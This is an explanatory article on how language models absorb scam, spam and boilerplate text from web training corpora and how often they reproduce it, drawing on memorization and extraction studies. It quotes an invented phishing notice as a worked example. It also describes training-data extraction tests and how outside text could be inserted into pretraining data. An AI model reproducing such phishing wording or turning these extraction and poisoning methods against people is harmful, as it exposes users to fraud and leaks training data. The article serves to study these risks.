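# Scam and spam text that language models repeat from their training data

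## How scam text enters training data, and what counts as repeating it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting how existing text continues. Their developers collect trillions of words of this text, mostly from the public web, which includes fake bank notices, casino advertising and pages written only to rank in search results. Models sometimes reproduce this material when users haven't asked for it.

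In deployed systems, researchers have documented Chinese gambling phrases in the output of OpenAI's GPT models and scam web addresses in code that models write. No known study measures how often a model produces scam text unasked, so nearly every figure on the subject is for something related, such as the number of spam pages in a training corpus or how often models copy training text of any kind.

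### Kinds of scam and spam text

Fraud on the web is repetitive. A scam template is a fraudulent or spam text that somebody publishes in many near-identical copies, changing the names, links and amounts. Phishing notices, for example, pose as a bank, a delivery firm or a mail provider and send the reader to a page that collects passwords. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report* from APWG, an industry group that pools reports of such pages, counted 892,494 phishing sites imitating 427 brands in the third quarter of 2025, or about 2,000 sites per brand. The count does not measure how similar the wording was, but two thousand imitations of one company's login page are unlikely to differ much. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* statistics give 2,198,814 phishing reports for May to July 2026, up from 1,536,540 in the previous three months, though several reports can concern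 the same page.

Fake-support notices claim that something is wrong with the reader's computer or account and give a number to call. The FBI's complaint center for internet crime received 47,794 complaints about technical and customer support in 2025, compared with 191,561 about phishing and spoofing (IC3, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, victims of fake support lost over $2 billion that year, which comes to more than $40,000 per complaint. Advance-fee letters, which promise a large sum in return for a smaller payment up front, accounted for 7,762 complaints. These letters travel mainly by email, so a web crawl probably collects them from mailing-list archives and from sites that reprint them as warnings.

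Gambling and adult ads sell a service that is illegal in many countries, while search-engine spam often sells nothing and fills pages with keywords or machine-written text to attract visitors. This spam usually harms each reader less than phishing does, but its volume can be enormous. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) audited the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2, a public training corpus whose makers had already filtered it and removed near-exact copies. One farm of machine-generated pages still accounted for 1,408,437 of these documents (5.32%), spread over 2,851 hosts. A native speaker labeling a blind sample judged 74% of the farm's documents defective. Adult spam was much rarer, and the largest of the three patterns they isolated covered 0.39% of documents.

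Training data also contains boilerplate, the standard text that many documents share, such as licenses, privacy notices and sales copy. Most of it is lawful and harmless, and it is more common than spam. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to sort a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens by format and topic. Product pages made up 11.5% of the corpus, spam and advertisements 2.2%, adult content 1.1% and legal notices 0.6%. The 2.2% does not measure fraud, because the spam category also includes pages with no apparent purpose, and a phishing page that reads like a help article may be classified as customer support. Judging by these shares alone, though, promotional text that a model repeats is more likely to come from a shop than from a scammer.

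### From a web page to an answer

Suppose a gang posts this invented phishing notice on 5,000 throwaway sites, posing as forty mail providers: "Your mailbox has exceeded its limit. Confirm your password within 24 hours to avoid suspension." Each copy has its own link and some other text around it.

Common Crawl, a nonprofit, runs a crawler that follows links and archives the pages it reaches, and most open training corpora start from its archive. The crawler will archive some of the 5,000 pages if they are still online when it visits, but many archived pages never reach a corpus. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced pages of nonsense from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze, into FineWeb, a corpus built from Common Crawl. Two of the crawls held 36 archived maze pages, and FineWeb contained one of them. That is consistent with a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, which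 let through 3.0% of the archived maze pages.

Next, extraction software strips out code, menus and layout and keeps the running text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated inserting outside text into archived pages. Extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments but none of the content of advertisements loaded by ad networks. A casino's message can therefore enter a corpus through a comment thread but not through a banner of that kind. Only 3.4% of pages had comments, however, and only 5.5% of the pages with an extracted comment passed the later filters. Multiplying these two rates by the extraction rate gives 0.13% of Common Crawl pages. For comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models.

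The cleaning of that corpus is public because the Allen Institute for AI publishes Olmo's data along with the model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes starting with 252.6 billion web documents. A blocklist of spam and adult addresses, a filter for common spam phrases and several cruder tests, such as length and language, cut these to 38.8 billion. Deduplication, which removes exact or near-exact copies, cut them to 9.7 billion and would remove most copies of the mailbox notice. But its last step, which removes repeated passages from otherwise different pages, only catches passages of at least 500 bytes, and the notice is about 100 bytes long. Some copies can therefore remain if no spam filter lists the notice's wording. The developers then graded the pages with an automatic quality classifier, dropped the low-graded ones and repeated the best up to seven times, so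 a scam page that reads like good prose could gain copies.

A tokenizer splits the remaining text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pretraining, the model receives the start of a document and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the actual next token more probable. Olmo 3 was trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text in the style of its sources and has not been trained as an assistant.

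Post-training supplies that. The model usually learns first from example prompts paired with responses, and reinforcement learning then optimizes it against ratings of its answers by people or other models (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, *SoK*, 2023). For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, post-training took about 9 days, compared with about 47 for everything before it. The mailbox notice is not used in this stage, because the new examples are conversations and exercises, and nothing in the procedure singles the notice out.

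An answer comes out one token at a time. The model computes the probabilities, a sampling program picks a token (the most probable one under greedy decoding, otherwise by weighted chance), and the model runs again on the lengthened text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token given the prompt, p₂ is that of the second given the prompt and the first token, and so on. The product shrinks fast unless every factor is close to 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a model reproduces a fifty-token passage in full about once in 200 tries. At 0.99 per token, it does so about three times in five. Frequent repetition of a passage in training pushes the factors toward 1. If somebody asks an assistant for a polite reminder about full mailboxes and the draft opens with "Your mailbox has exceeded", the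 rest of the scam notice may be the most likely continuation.

### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Lawyers and engineers have often meant different things by "memorization". *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) offers definitions that also work well for scam text. A model has memorized a piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. Memorization happens during training, whether or not the model ever outputs the text. Regurgitation is when the model outputs such a copy, whatever the user intended, and extraction is when a user deliberately gets it to do so.

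Extraction is the easiest of the three to test. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string *s* extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain *s* directly after some *k*-token string *p*, and the model produces *s* when prompted with *p* under greedy decoding. In their example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model completes "My phone number is" with the number. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the common version of the test, which gives the model 50 tokens and requires an exact match over the next 50. A failed test is weak evidence that the model hasn't stored the text because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, a better method might extract it. Extraction figures therefore understate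 what a model has stored. They are also a poor guide to ordinary use, since few people prompt a model with the first half of a phishing page.

A model can produce a short passage from its training data without having stored it, so the length of a match matters. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an earlier Olmo model, with matched passages from outside it. Given the preceding text, the model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages, but also for about 1.8% of the others. Predictability therefore accounted for roughly a quarter of the apparent successes. A safer threshold is 50 tokens, or about 25 English words, and a long match is a stretch of output at least that long that occurs word for word in the training data. *Extracting memorized pieces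 of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that when such a passage is also distinctive, only storage inside the model can explain the match.

This threshold works badly for scam text. The mailbox notice has about 20 tokens and a casino's name only a few, so a count of long matches misses both when they appear alone. A match with a longer template can break where the output and the stored copy name different banks. Cooper and colleagues allow for such differences by treating near-duplicates as training data, reasoning that the model has seen the content, whereas most earlier work counts only exact copies.

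### Four things that look like regurgitation

A user who finds a phishing notice in a chatbot's answer cannot tell from the words alone that training data put it there.

| Cause | Where the words come from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regurgitation | Training data, by way of the model's weights | A long match in the corpus; the text still appears with search switched off and nothing like it in the prompt |
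| A scam written on request | Fresh composition, or text in the user's own prompt | The request; no long match in the corpus |
| A scam page found by live search | A page that the search tool fetched during the conversation | The text goes away with search switched off; the page may be newer than the training cutoff |
| An invented web address | A plausible guess | The address is missing from the corpus and did not exist before the cutoff |
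| A paid advertisement | The company's advertising system | An advertising label; the text is absent when the model runs by itself |

A model asked for a phishing email may compose one or recite a template from its training data, and only a search of the corpus can show which it did. Copying text that was already in the prompt is not evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues told the assistant version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere, and it repeated both sets at equal rates. The same applies to live search, which places the fetched page in the model's input. Because that scam page can also be in the training data, a test with search switched off is better evidence than the presence of a link to a source.

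Hartmann and colleagues note that hallucination, the production of plausible content with no basis in the training data or the input, can be mistaken for memorization, which makes invented addresses harder to classify. A model cannot have memorized an address that first appeared after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. An address older than the cutoff may have been memorized, but a guess such as a brand name followed by "support" can also match a real site by chance. Registration dates can mislead too, since a criminal could register an address after noticing that models invent it. Agreement between models is further evidence of memorization. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) found 2,029 malicious domains that all four of the models it tested produced, and the models would be unlikely to guess so many of the same domains independently.

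Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish between a model and the system around it. A chatbot is a system that may add search results or advertising to what the model writes, so a scam notice in the chat window can come from outside the model. The chatbot may also block output that matches known text, so the absence of scams in the chat window does not prove that the model has stored none.

The strongest of these checks, searching the training corpus for a match, requires access to that corpus. Anyone can run it for the Olmo models. OpenAI does not publish the training corpora for its GPT models, so outsiders who study their output have to rely on cutoff dates, tests without search, and public web data as a stand-in for the corpus.

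## How often models copy training text without being asked

A model may copy a long passage from its training data in fewer than 1% of its outputs or in more than 40%, depending mostly on the prompt. The high rates come from base models given no prompt, and most of what they copy is computer code and licenses. These rates are at best an upper limit on how often models copy scam text.

### A streaming site's rules in the output of GPT-2

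Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) made an early measurement in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, using GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. They had its largest version generate 200,000 texts of 256 tokens each, with no prompt except a marker for the beginning of a text. They then sorted the texts by the probability GPT-2 assigned to them and read the most probable ones. Some contained the entire MIT License, a standard permission notice for software. Others contained the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a video streaming site, which appeared in several hundred of the 200,000 texts, or more than 0.1%.

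The guidelines are harmless, but scam templates recur across the web in much the same way. Carlini and colleagues think everything they found this way had probably appeared many times in the training data, even though OpenAI had removed duplicate documents.

For a wider search, the researchers added 400,000 samples. Half had extra randomness in the first 20 tokens, and half began with 5 to 10 tokens of web text. They ranked the samples in six ways, picked 1,800 from near the top of the rankings and searched the web for each one. OpenAI then checked the picks against the training data. These checks found 604 distinct memorized examples, which the researchers sorted by hand.

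Promotional content made up 45 (7.5%) of the 604 memorized examples. News accounted for 109, logs and error reports for 79, and licenses, terms of use and copyright notices for 54. The promotional examples include advertisements for books, beauty products and software. One contains a working link to an author's page on Patreon, a site where fans pay creators, along with a list of earlier donors. Five examples were pornographic, often lists of performers. The researchers had no category for fraud or spam, so a dubious advertisement would be counted among the 45 without being labelled. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021), a summary for general readers, adds that about 13% of the memorized examples contained names or contact details. GPT-2 could therefore reproduce a phone number exactly, and the phone number is the harmful part of a fake-support notice.

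Dividing by all 600,000 samples gives a rate of 0.1% for memorized text and 0.0075% for promotional text. Both are lower bounds. Carlini and colleagues call the 0.1% an "extremely loose lower bound" because they inspected only 1,800 samples. They also removed near-duplicates before counting, so the hundreds of copies of the Vaughn Live guidelines add little to the total. Two of the rankings may also have missed some repeated text. They favored samples that the large GPT-2 rated as far more probable than a smaller GPT-2 did, but a small model can also learn a text that it sees thousands of times.

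### Searching the whole corpus

Looking up passages from millions of outputs by hand would take too long, so later studies search an index of the training corpus, usually a suffix array. The array lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. A program can then find any phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens.

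The program can use the same sorted list to find the longest match. It takes the output from a given position onward and finds where that text would fall in the list. The corpus passage with the longest match must be one of the two neighbors at that spot. Suppose a model writes "Dear user. Your mailbox has exceeded its limit today", and the corpus contains the mailbox notice invented earlier. Starting at "Your", the program matches six words and stops at "today". Repeating the lookup from every position finds the longest stretch of output that occurs anywhere in the training data.

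A six-word match is far too short to show memorization. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, looked for a reliable threshold by comparing news articles with an older training corpus. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they set the threshold at 50 to be careful.

Later evidence mostly supports that choice. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) found that sentences that do not occur whole in the training data had longest matches averaging 6.5 to 8 tokens, although one ran to 49. The test by Cooper and colleagues produced many false alarms at 10 tokens but works better at 50. At that length, Barmina and colleagues report, the model exactly completed 0.74% of the training passages, compared with 0.02% of passages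 from elsewhere. Cooper and colleagues recommend measuring the rate of chance matches separately for each kind of text. Barmina and colleagues did not do so for their own outputs, and formulaic text probably produces more chance matches than news does.

Nasr and colleagues applied the 50-token rule to nine open models with public training data. Each model generated a billion tokens from prompts of five consecutive Wikipedia tokens. The share of output tokens in long matches with the training data ranged from 0.16% for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters to 1.44% for a RedPajama model with 7 billion. Larger models generally copied more.

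Nasr and colleagues also counted distinct 50-token strings and found between 365,000 and 2.9 million per model, so the copying draws on a wide range of documents rather than one passage repeated many times. GPT-2, by contrast, produced hundreds of identical guidelines. These percentages are shares of tokens, which are lower than shares of outputs because a single long match is enough to make a whole output count.

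### One model, five kinds of prompt

Five tokens of Wikipedia text are an unusual prompt, and other inputs may lead to a different amount of copying. Barmina and colleagues tested this directly. They distinguish a model's capability to copy, which shows when somebody tries to extract training text, from its propensity to copy, which shows when nobody is trying. They measured both on the same models and looked up every output in the full training corpus.

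The researchers used three base models. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma after further training, two thirds of it on Dynaword, a Danish corpus, and one third on the Common Pile. The third model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, was trained on Dolma 3. The researchers checked DFM Decoder against both of its corpora, which made four pairs of model and corpus. Indexing Dolma 3 alone took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time and produced a 52-terabyte index.

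Each pair went through five settings:

- no prompt, only the start-of-document marker
- the marker and one very common word, such as "The"
- an everyday sentence from Tatoeba, a collection that volunteers write
- a sentence that resembles the training data but comes from a source outside it, such as a Wikipedia article newer than the corpus
- the first 50 tokens of an actual training document, as in an extraction test

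The researchers generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens in each setting, for a total of 200,000. The three settings that used sentences or document openings each had 1,000 prompts, with ten outputs per prompt. The researchers discarded any test sentence that already occurred in the training data, because using it as a prompt would have been an attempt to extract training text. For Dolma 3, this removed 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences. They also excluded matches that consisted of one repeated phrase.

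The table gives the share of outputs with a long match.

| Model and corpus | No prompt | One common word | Everyday sentence | Sentence close to the training data | Start of a training document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
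| Olmo 3, Dolma 3 | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

Models copied little when prompted with ordinary sentences, between 0.4% and 0.9%. Copying rose to between 1.4% and 2.8% with sentences closer to the training data, and to between 9.0% and 13.6% with the opening of a real training document. Unexpectedly, three of the four pairs of model and dataset copied more with no prompt than from the opening of a training document, and Olmo 3 copied more than four times as much. The exception was DFM Decoder on the Common Pile, because the model mostly writes Danish without a prompt and the Common Pile is in English.

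Barmina and colleagues do not explain why models copy so much when given an empty prompt. One plausible reason is that the model has to begin some kind of document, and code files and license notices begin in only a few ways. When the prompt is a sentence about somebody's dinner, few memorized passages fit the subject.

To compare settings, the researchers use a propensity score:

PM = f_p / (f_p + f_c)

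The score is f_p / (f_p + f_c), where f_p is the rate of copying when nobody tries to elicit it and f_c is the rate when the prompt is the start of a training document. The score is 0.5 if the two rates are equal, 0 if the model copies only when given the start of a training document, and 1 if it copies only when nobody tries to elicit it. For Olmo 3 without a prompt, the long-match rates give 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0), or about 0.82. With everyday sentences and sentences close to the training data as prompts, the scores for the four pairs lie between 0.035 and 0.220.

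The score is relative, so a model that copies in 1% of outputs in both conditions gets the same 0.5 as one that copies in 30% in both. It also becomes unstable when both rates are tiny. In the researchers' example, rates of 0.2% and 0.4% give a score of 0.33, and raising the lower rate to 0.3% increases the score to 0.43. The plain rates are therefore more informative for scam text, which is presumably rare.

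In the study, when the prompt was the start of a training document, only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs correctly continued that document for 50 tokens. The great majority of long matches came from other documents. An ordinary extraction test would have missed these because it compares each output only with the document the prompt came from.

The chance of seeing copied text also rises with repeated use. Between 3.3% and 7.2% of the everyday sentences led to a long match in at least one of their ten outputs. A service that answers millions of requests would regularly produce even rare cases of copying if it copied at the same rate as these base models.

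### What the copied passages were

For each pair and setting, Barmina and colleagues inspected 100 outputs that matched training text. They first took outputs that appear in full in a training document, then those with the longest partial matches. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the passages into loops, code, licenses and "other", and the researchers checked its labels.

Without a prompt, Olmo 3 copied mainly programming exercises and code, which made up 72 of the 100 outputs. About half of Comma's copies contained code and about half contained license notices, and some contained both. Comma also copied publishers' front matter, citation pages for datasets and maintenance pages from wikis. When prompted with a single common word, Olmo 3 produced mostly "other" text (81 of 97 long matches), such as problem statements, wiki pages and reading-comprehension passages. When prompted with everyday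 sentences, Comma often copied from the Bible.

There is no category for spam or advertising, and no scam appears in the descriptions of what the models copied. The closest thing to advertising comes from the Danish corpus, from which DFM Decoder reproduced formulaic 18th- and 19th-century newspaper notices of sales, rentals and auctions. These notices are lawful, but they show that a model can learn a commercial template and reproduce it without a prompt.

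The absence of scams from these descriptions is weak evidence that the models never copy them. The "Other" category includes templated web text, and nobody broke it down further. Few outputs were inspected. Even a random sample of 100 matches would miss a kind of text that makes up 1% of all matches more than a third of the time, and this sample was weighted toward full copies and very long passages, while many scam notices are short. The Common Pile and Dynaword are curated collections in which spam is presumably scarce. Only the Olmo 3 results come from a corpus built mainly from web crawls, and Olmo 3's developers had filtered that corpus for spam.

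After sentences close to the training data, the models often produced boilerplate from the same genre. For example, a model might add an open-access license notice after an academic-style sentence. A sentence in the style of an account warning could similarly lead to a phishing notice, although the study reports no such case.

### An upper limit for Olmo 3

Most of Olmo 3's copying without a prompt is code, which makes 41.4% a poor guide to scam prose. Barmina and colleagues also calculated the rates without code-like outputs, and these allow a tighter limit. With no prompt, 82.3% of Olmo 3's outputs are code-like, which leaves 17.7%. Of these, 8.7% contain a long match. Multiplying the two gives the share of all outputs that copy a long passage of prose of any kind:

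0.177 × 0.087 ≈ 0.015, or 1.5%

The same sum works for the other settings.

| What Olmo 3 receives | Outputs that are not code-like | Long matches among these | Share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 17.7% | 8.7% | 1.5% |
| One common word | 89.1% | 7.7% | 6.9% |
| Everyday sentence | 99.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Sentence close to the training data | 99.2% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Start of a training document | 84.0% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

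Olmo 3 produces over four times as much copied prose when prompted with a single common word as with no prompt, simply because the word leads it to write prose more often. Allowing for sampling error in the match rates, the limit is 1.3% to 1.8% without a prompt and 6.3% to 7.3% with one word.

Scam text makes up an unknown part of these shares. Wettig and colleagues classified 2.2% of documents in another cleaned web corpus as spam and advertisements. If copied prose contained the same proportion, Olmo 3 would copy a long stretch of spam or advertising in about 3 of every 10,000 outputs without a prompt, and in about 15 of every 10,000 after one common word. The true figures could be much higher or lower. Spam is more repetitive than most text, which makes memorization more likely, but Olmo 3's filters removed much of it before training. The 2.2% also covers spam and advertising in general,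 not just fraud.

The limit also leaves out some scam and spam text. The test for code-like text excludes any output in which fewer than half of the characters are letters, which could include a casino page full of prices, phone numbers and links. A scam address inside a program would count as code. Because the limit is based on long matches, it also misses short notices and templates in which a name has changed.

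Lowering the threshold to 20 tokens would catch some of these. At that threshold, 8.9% of Olmo 3's outputs contain a match when the prompt is an everyday sentence, and 39.4% do when it is one common word, with code included. But accidental matches become a problem at that length. Of the test sentences that resemble Dolma 3 but do not occur in it, 0.8% still shared 20 or more tokens with the corpus. These test sentences averaged only 13 tokens, so few were long enough to match, and outputs of 256 tokens have many more chances of an accidental match.

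### Assistants without their chat format

Barmina and colleagues tested only base models, and they warn that post-training could raise or lower the rates of copying. People mostly use assistants instead, which receive each message inside a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking.

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) removed the template and gave 16 models from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families short openings with no topic, such as "Actually,". They collected 256,000 outputs, and the subjects differed by family. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their outputs and mathematics in 24.6%, while the Llama models' most common subject was literature, at 9.1%.

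Some outputs repeated endlessly, from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. Llama's repeated text included working links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts. Like scam text, these links send the reader to a stranger's page that nobody asked about. Kwon and Zou classified the outputs by topic but did not compare them with training data, so the links could be memorized or could match real accounts by chance.

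With the template in place, the models often responded to the same openings by briefly asking what the user wanted instead. An assistant in its normal format therefore tends to avoid the empty-page situation in which base models copy most. Nasr and colleagues saw a similar contrast in 2023. As long as the model behind ChatGPT behaved like a chatbot, it appeared to copy about fifty times less than any earlier model.

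### Assistants given ordinary requests

The most direct evidence on everyday use comes from Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They gave assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 harmless requests across 15 writing tasks, including short stories, essays, film reviews, tutorials and encyclopedia articles. The models date from 2024 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1.

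The companies have not disclosed their training data, so the researchers instead searched a 10-terabyte snapshot of the public web that ends in March 2022. The search therefore misses text that the models learned from newer or private sources. The researchers also used a different threshold, counting a stretch of output if at least 50 characters of it appear word for word in the snapshot, excluding anything already in the request. Fifty characters is roughly a quarter to a third of 50 tokens. The mailbox notice has 95 characters, so it would meet this threshold but not the 50-token one.

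By this measure, between 7% (Gemini) and just over 15% (Claude 3 Opus) of the assistants' text also appears on the web. Much of it is stock phrasing that wouldn't normally count as memorization, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Longer matches are far rarer, with about 2.5% of outputs containing a match of 100 characters and about 0.01% containing one of 1,000. Fifty tokens come to 150 to 200 characters, so fewer than 2.5% of outputs would meet the 50-token rule, at least when measured against this snapshot. That is compatible with the 0.4% to 0.9% that Barmina and colleagues found for base models prompted with everyday sentences, although the two studies used different models and searched different text.

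The amount of copying varied widely by task. On average, more than 27% of each encyclopedia article matched text on the web, while half of the short stories written for prompts from a Reddit forum contained no 50-character match. The longest copies included 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, from Claude 3 Opus, and 1,024 characters of code for setting up a web server, from Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers examined the longest match from each of nine models, and six of these contained code. Nobody had explicitly asked for code, but some of the requested tutorials needed it.

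Aerni and colleagues tested whether assistants' overlap with web text simply reflects how people write. They compared the assistants' output with human texts newer than the models' training data: 1,000 short stories, 1,000 answers from a forum for simple explanations and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb. The median human text in each group had no overlap with the web snapshot, while the median for assistants was as high as 7.5%. The assistants' average overlap was also higher than the human average for stories and explanations.

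Film reviews were the exception, with a human average above 7%, because some were plagiarized. Of 135 reviews that overlapped with the snapshot for at least 80% of their length, 101 were copies of older IMDb reviews and 21 came from other websites. People rarely produce a 50-character match unless they are copying, in which case they copy all or most of a text.

When models wrote news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before the training cutoff as for events after it. This suggests that part of the gap comes from training data, and not just from the models' use of clichés.

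Instructing a model not to copy reduces copying but does not eliminate it. Aerni and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation. A prompt telling the model to avoid any existing text on the internet cut the average overlap of the Llama models from about 16% to about 6%, but some outputs still contained copied stretches of 600 to 700 characters. A general-purpose assistant prompt, adapted from the one Anthropic used for Claude, had a smaller effect and left matches above about 100 characters as common as before.

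None of the 15 tasks calls for sales copy, a customer-service message or a security notice, the requests most likely to lead a model toward a scam template. The researchers also analyzed 72,839 real user conversations with older models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and found similar amounts of overlap. Some of those users may well have asked for marketing emails or account warnings, but the researchers did not report how much of the matching text was spam.

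## Why repeated text and templates are memorized

The prompt heavily affects how much a model copies, but which passages it copies depends mainly on how often they occurred in its training data. *FictionalQA* (2025), which introduces a dataset for studying memorization, calls this effect of repetition the most widely corroborated result in the field. Scam templates should therefore be good candidates for memorization, since scammers publish them in thousands of copies. But the copies differ in their names, links and amounts, and a model can learn a template's wording without learning any single copy.

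### How copies add up

Suppose a model in training receives "Your mailbox has exceeded its", from the phishing notice invented earlier, and gives the next word, "limit", a probability of 0.2. The training procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, and works out how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The next time the model receives the same words, it will give "limit" a somewhat higher probability. The other tokens of the notice become more probable in the same way.

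A single copy of a text usually has little lasting effect on the model's weights, because later training on billions of other tokens partly undoes the adjustment it caused. Each further copy adjusts the weights in much the same direction, so if copies appear often enough, their effects build up faster than other text undoes them. The adjustments shrink as a token's probability approaches 1, because there is less loss left to remove.

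The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so even small increases in token probabilities near 1 make a long passage much more likely. For a passage of 50 tokens, the product is as follows.

| Probability of each token | Probability of the whole passage |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 60.5% |
| 0.999 | 95.1% |

Raising the probability of each token in a 50-token passage from 0.90 to 0.99 is an increase of only a tenth per token, but these increases multiply, making the whole passage about 117 times as likely (1.1^50 ≈ 117). A single unpredictable token can make an exact copy unlikely. If 49 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the last one, perhaps a company name, has 0.02, the model produces the exact passage only 1.2% of the time.

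### Model size, copies and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues made an early systematic measurement in 2022, using the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, and their training corpus, the Pile. They picked sequences that occur in the corpus between 2 and about 900 times, gave the models everything except the last 50 tokens, and checked whether the models completed those exactly. Three factors had a log-linear effect, which means that multiplying the factor by a fixed amount adds a fixed number of percentage points to the success rate:

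- **Model size.** A model ten times as large completed 19 percentage points more of the sequences.
- **Number of copies.** The models rarely completed sequences with only a few copies, and the rate climbed steadily with each multiplication of the count.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model completed 33% of the sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

These percentages are high because the researchers deliberately chose a sample full of repeated text. They estimate that the largest model memorized at least 1% of the whole Pile.

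The researchers also checked whether larger models complete more sequences simply because they predict text better. They gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different corpus. It completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Most of the GPT-Neo completions were therefore memorized.

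Few users supply hundreds of tokens of a scam page, so the effect of prompt length is fairly reassuring for ordinary use. But it doesn't apply to text a model writes without a prompt. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) provide the best early evidence on such text in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They sampled unprompted text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often each 100-character sequence from the training data appeared in it. On average, a sequence with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one.

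If the models had reproduced text in proportion to its frequency, the factor would have been ten. Kandpal and colleagues do not establish the cause, but compounding is a plausible explanation. A hundred characters is around 30 tokens, and raising each token's probability by about a quarter makes the whole sequence 1,000 times as likely.

This steep growth is compatible with the gentler log-linear curve because the two studies measure different things. Carlini and colleagues tested only whether a model can complete a passage, so a passage that already passes can't score any higher. Kandpal and colleagues counted how many times a model writes the passage, which can keep rising.

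Still, only about one in 1,000 of the 100-character stretches the models generated was copied from the training data, and even heavily repeated sequences appeared far less often in the output than in the training data. The models copied more when the sampling program chose only among the few most probable tokens, as many deployed systems do to some degree.

Web corpora contain many passages repeated often enough to make memorization more likely. Kandpal and colleagues examined OpenWebText and C4, two corpora whose makers had already removed duplicate pages. Both still contained millions of 400-character sequences that appeared ten or more times, and some sequences appeared tens of thousands of times. Advertisements are common among these sequences. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that when a model trained on C4 generated text without a prompt, the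 memorized passages came mostly from advertisements.

### Copies relative to the size of the corpus

Heavily repeated text is often also simple, so studies of naturally occurring copies can't fully separate the effects of repetition and simplicity. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting the copies themselves. They took book passages, short biographies, test questions and other texts, randomly assigned each one a number of copies between 0 and 256, and added them to a cleaned web corpus. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

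One of their tests compares the probabilities that a model assigns to inserted passages and to similar passages it never saw. The score is the chance that the method ranks a random inserted passage as more familiar than a random unseen one, so 0.5 means guessing. For passages from little-read books, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens gave these scores:

| Copies in training | Score |
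|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.0 |

A high score only shows that the passage left a trace in the model, not that the model would write it unasked.

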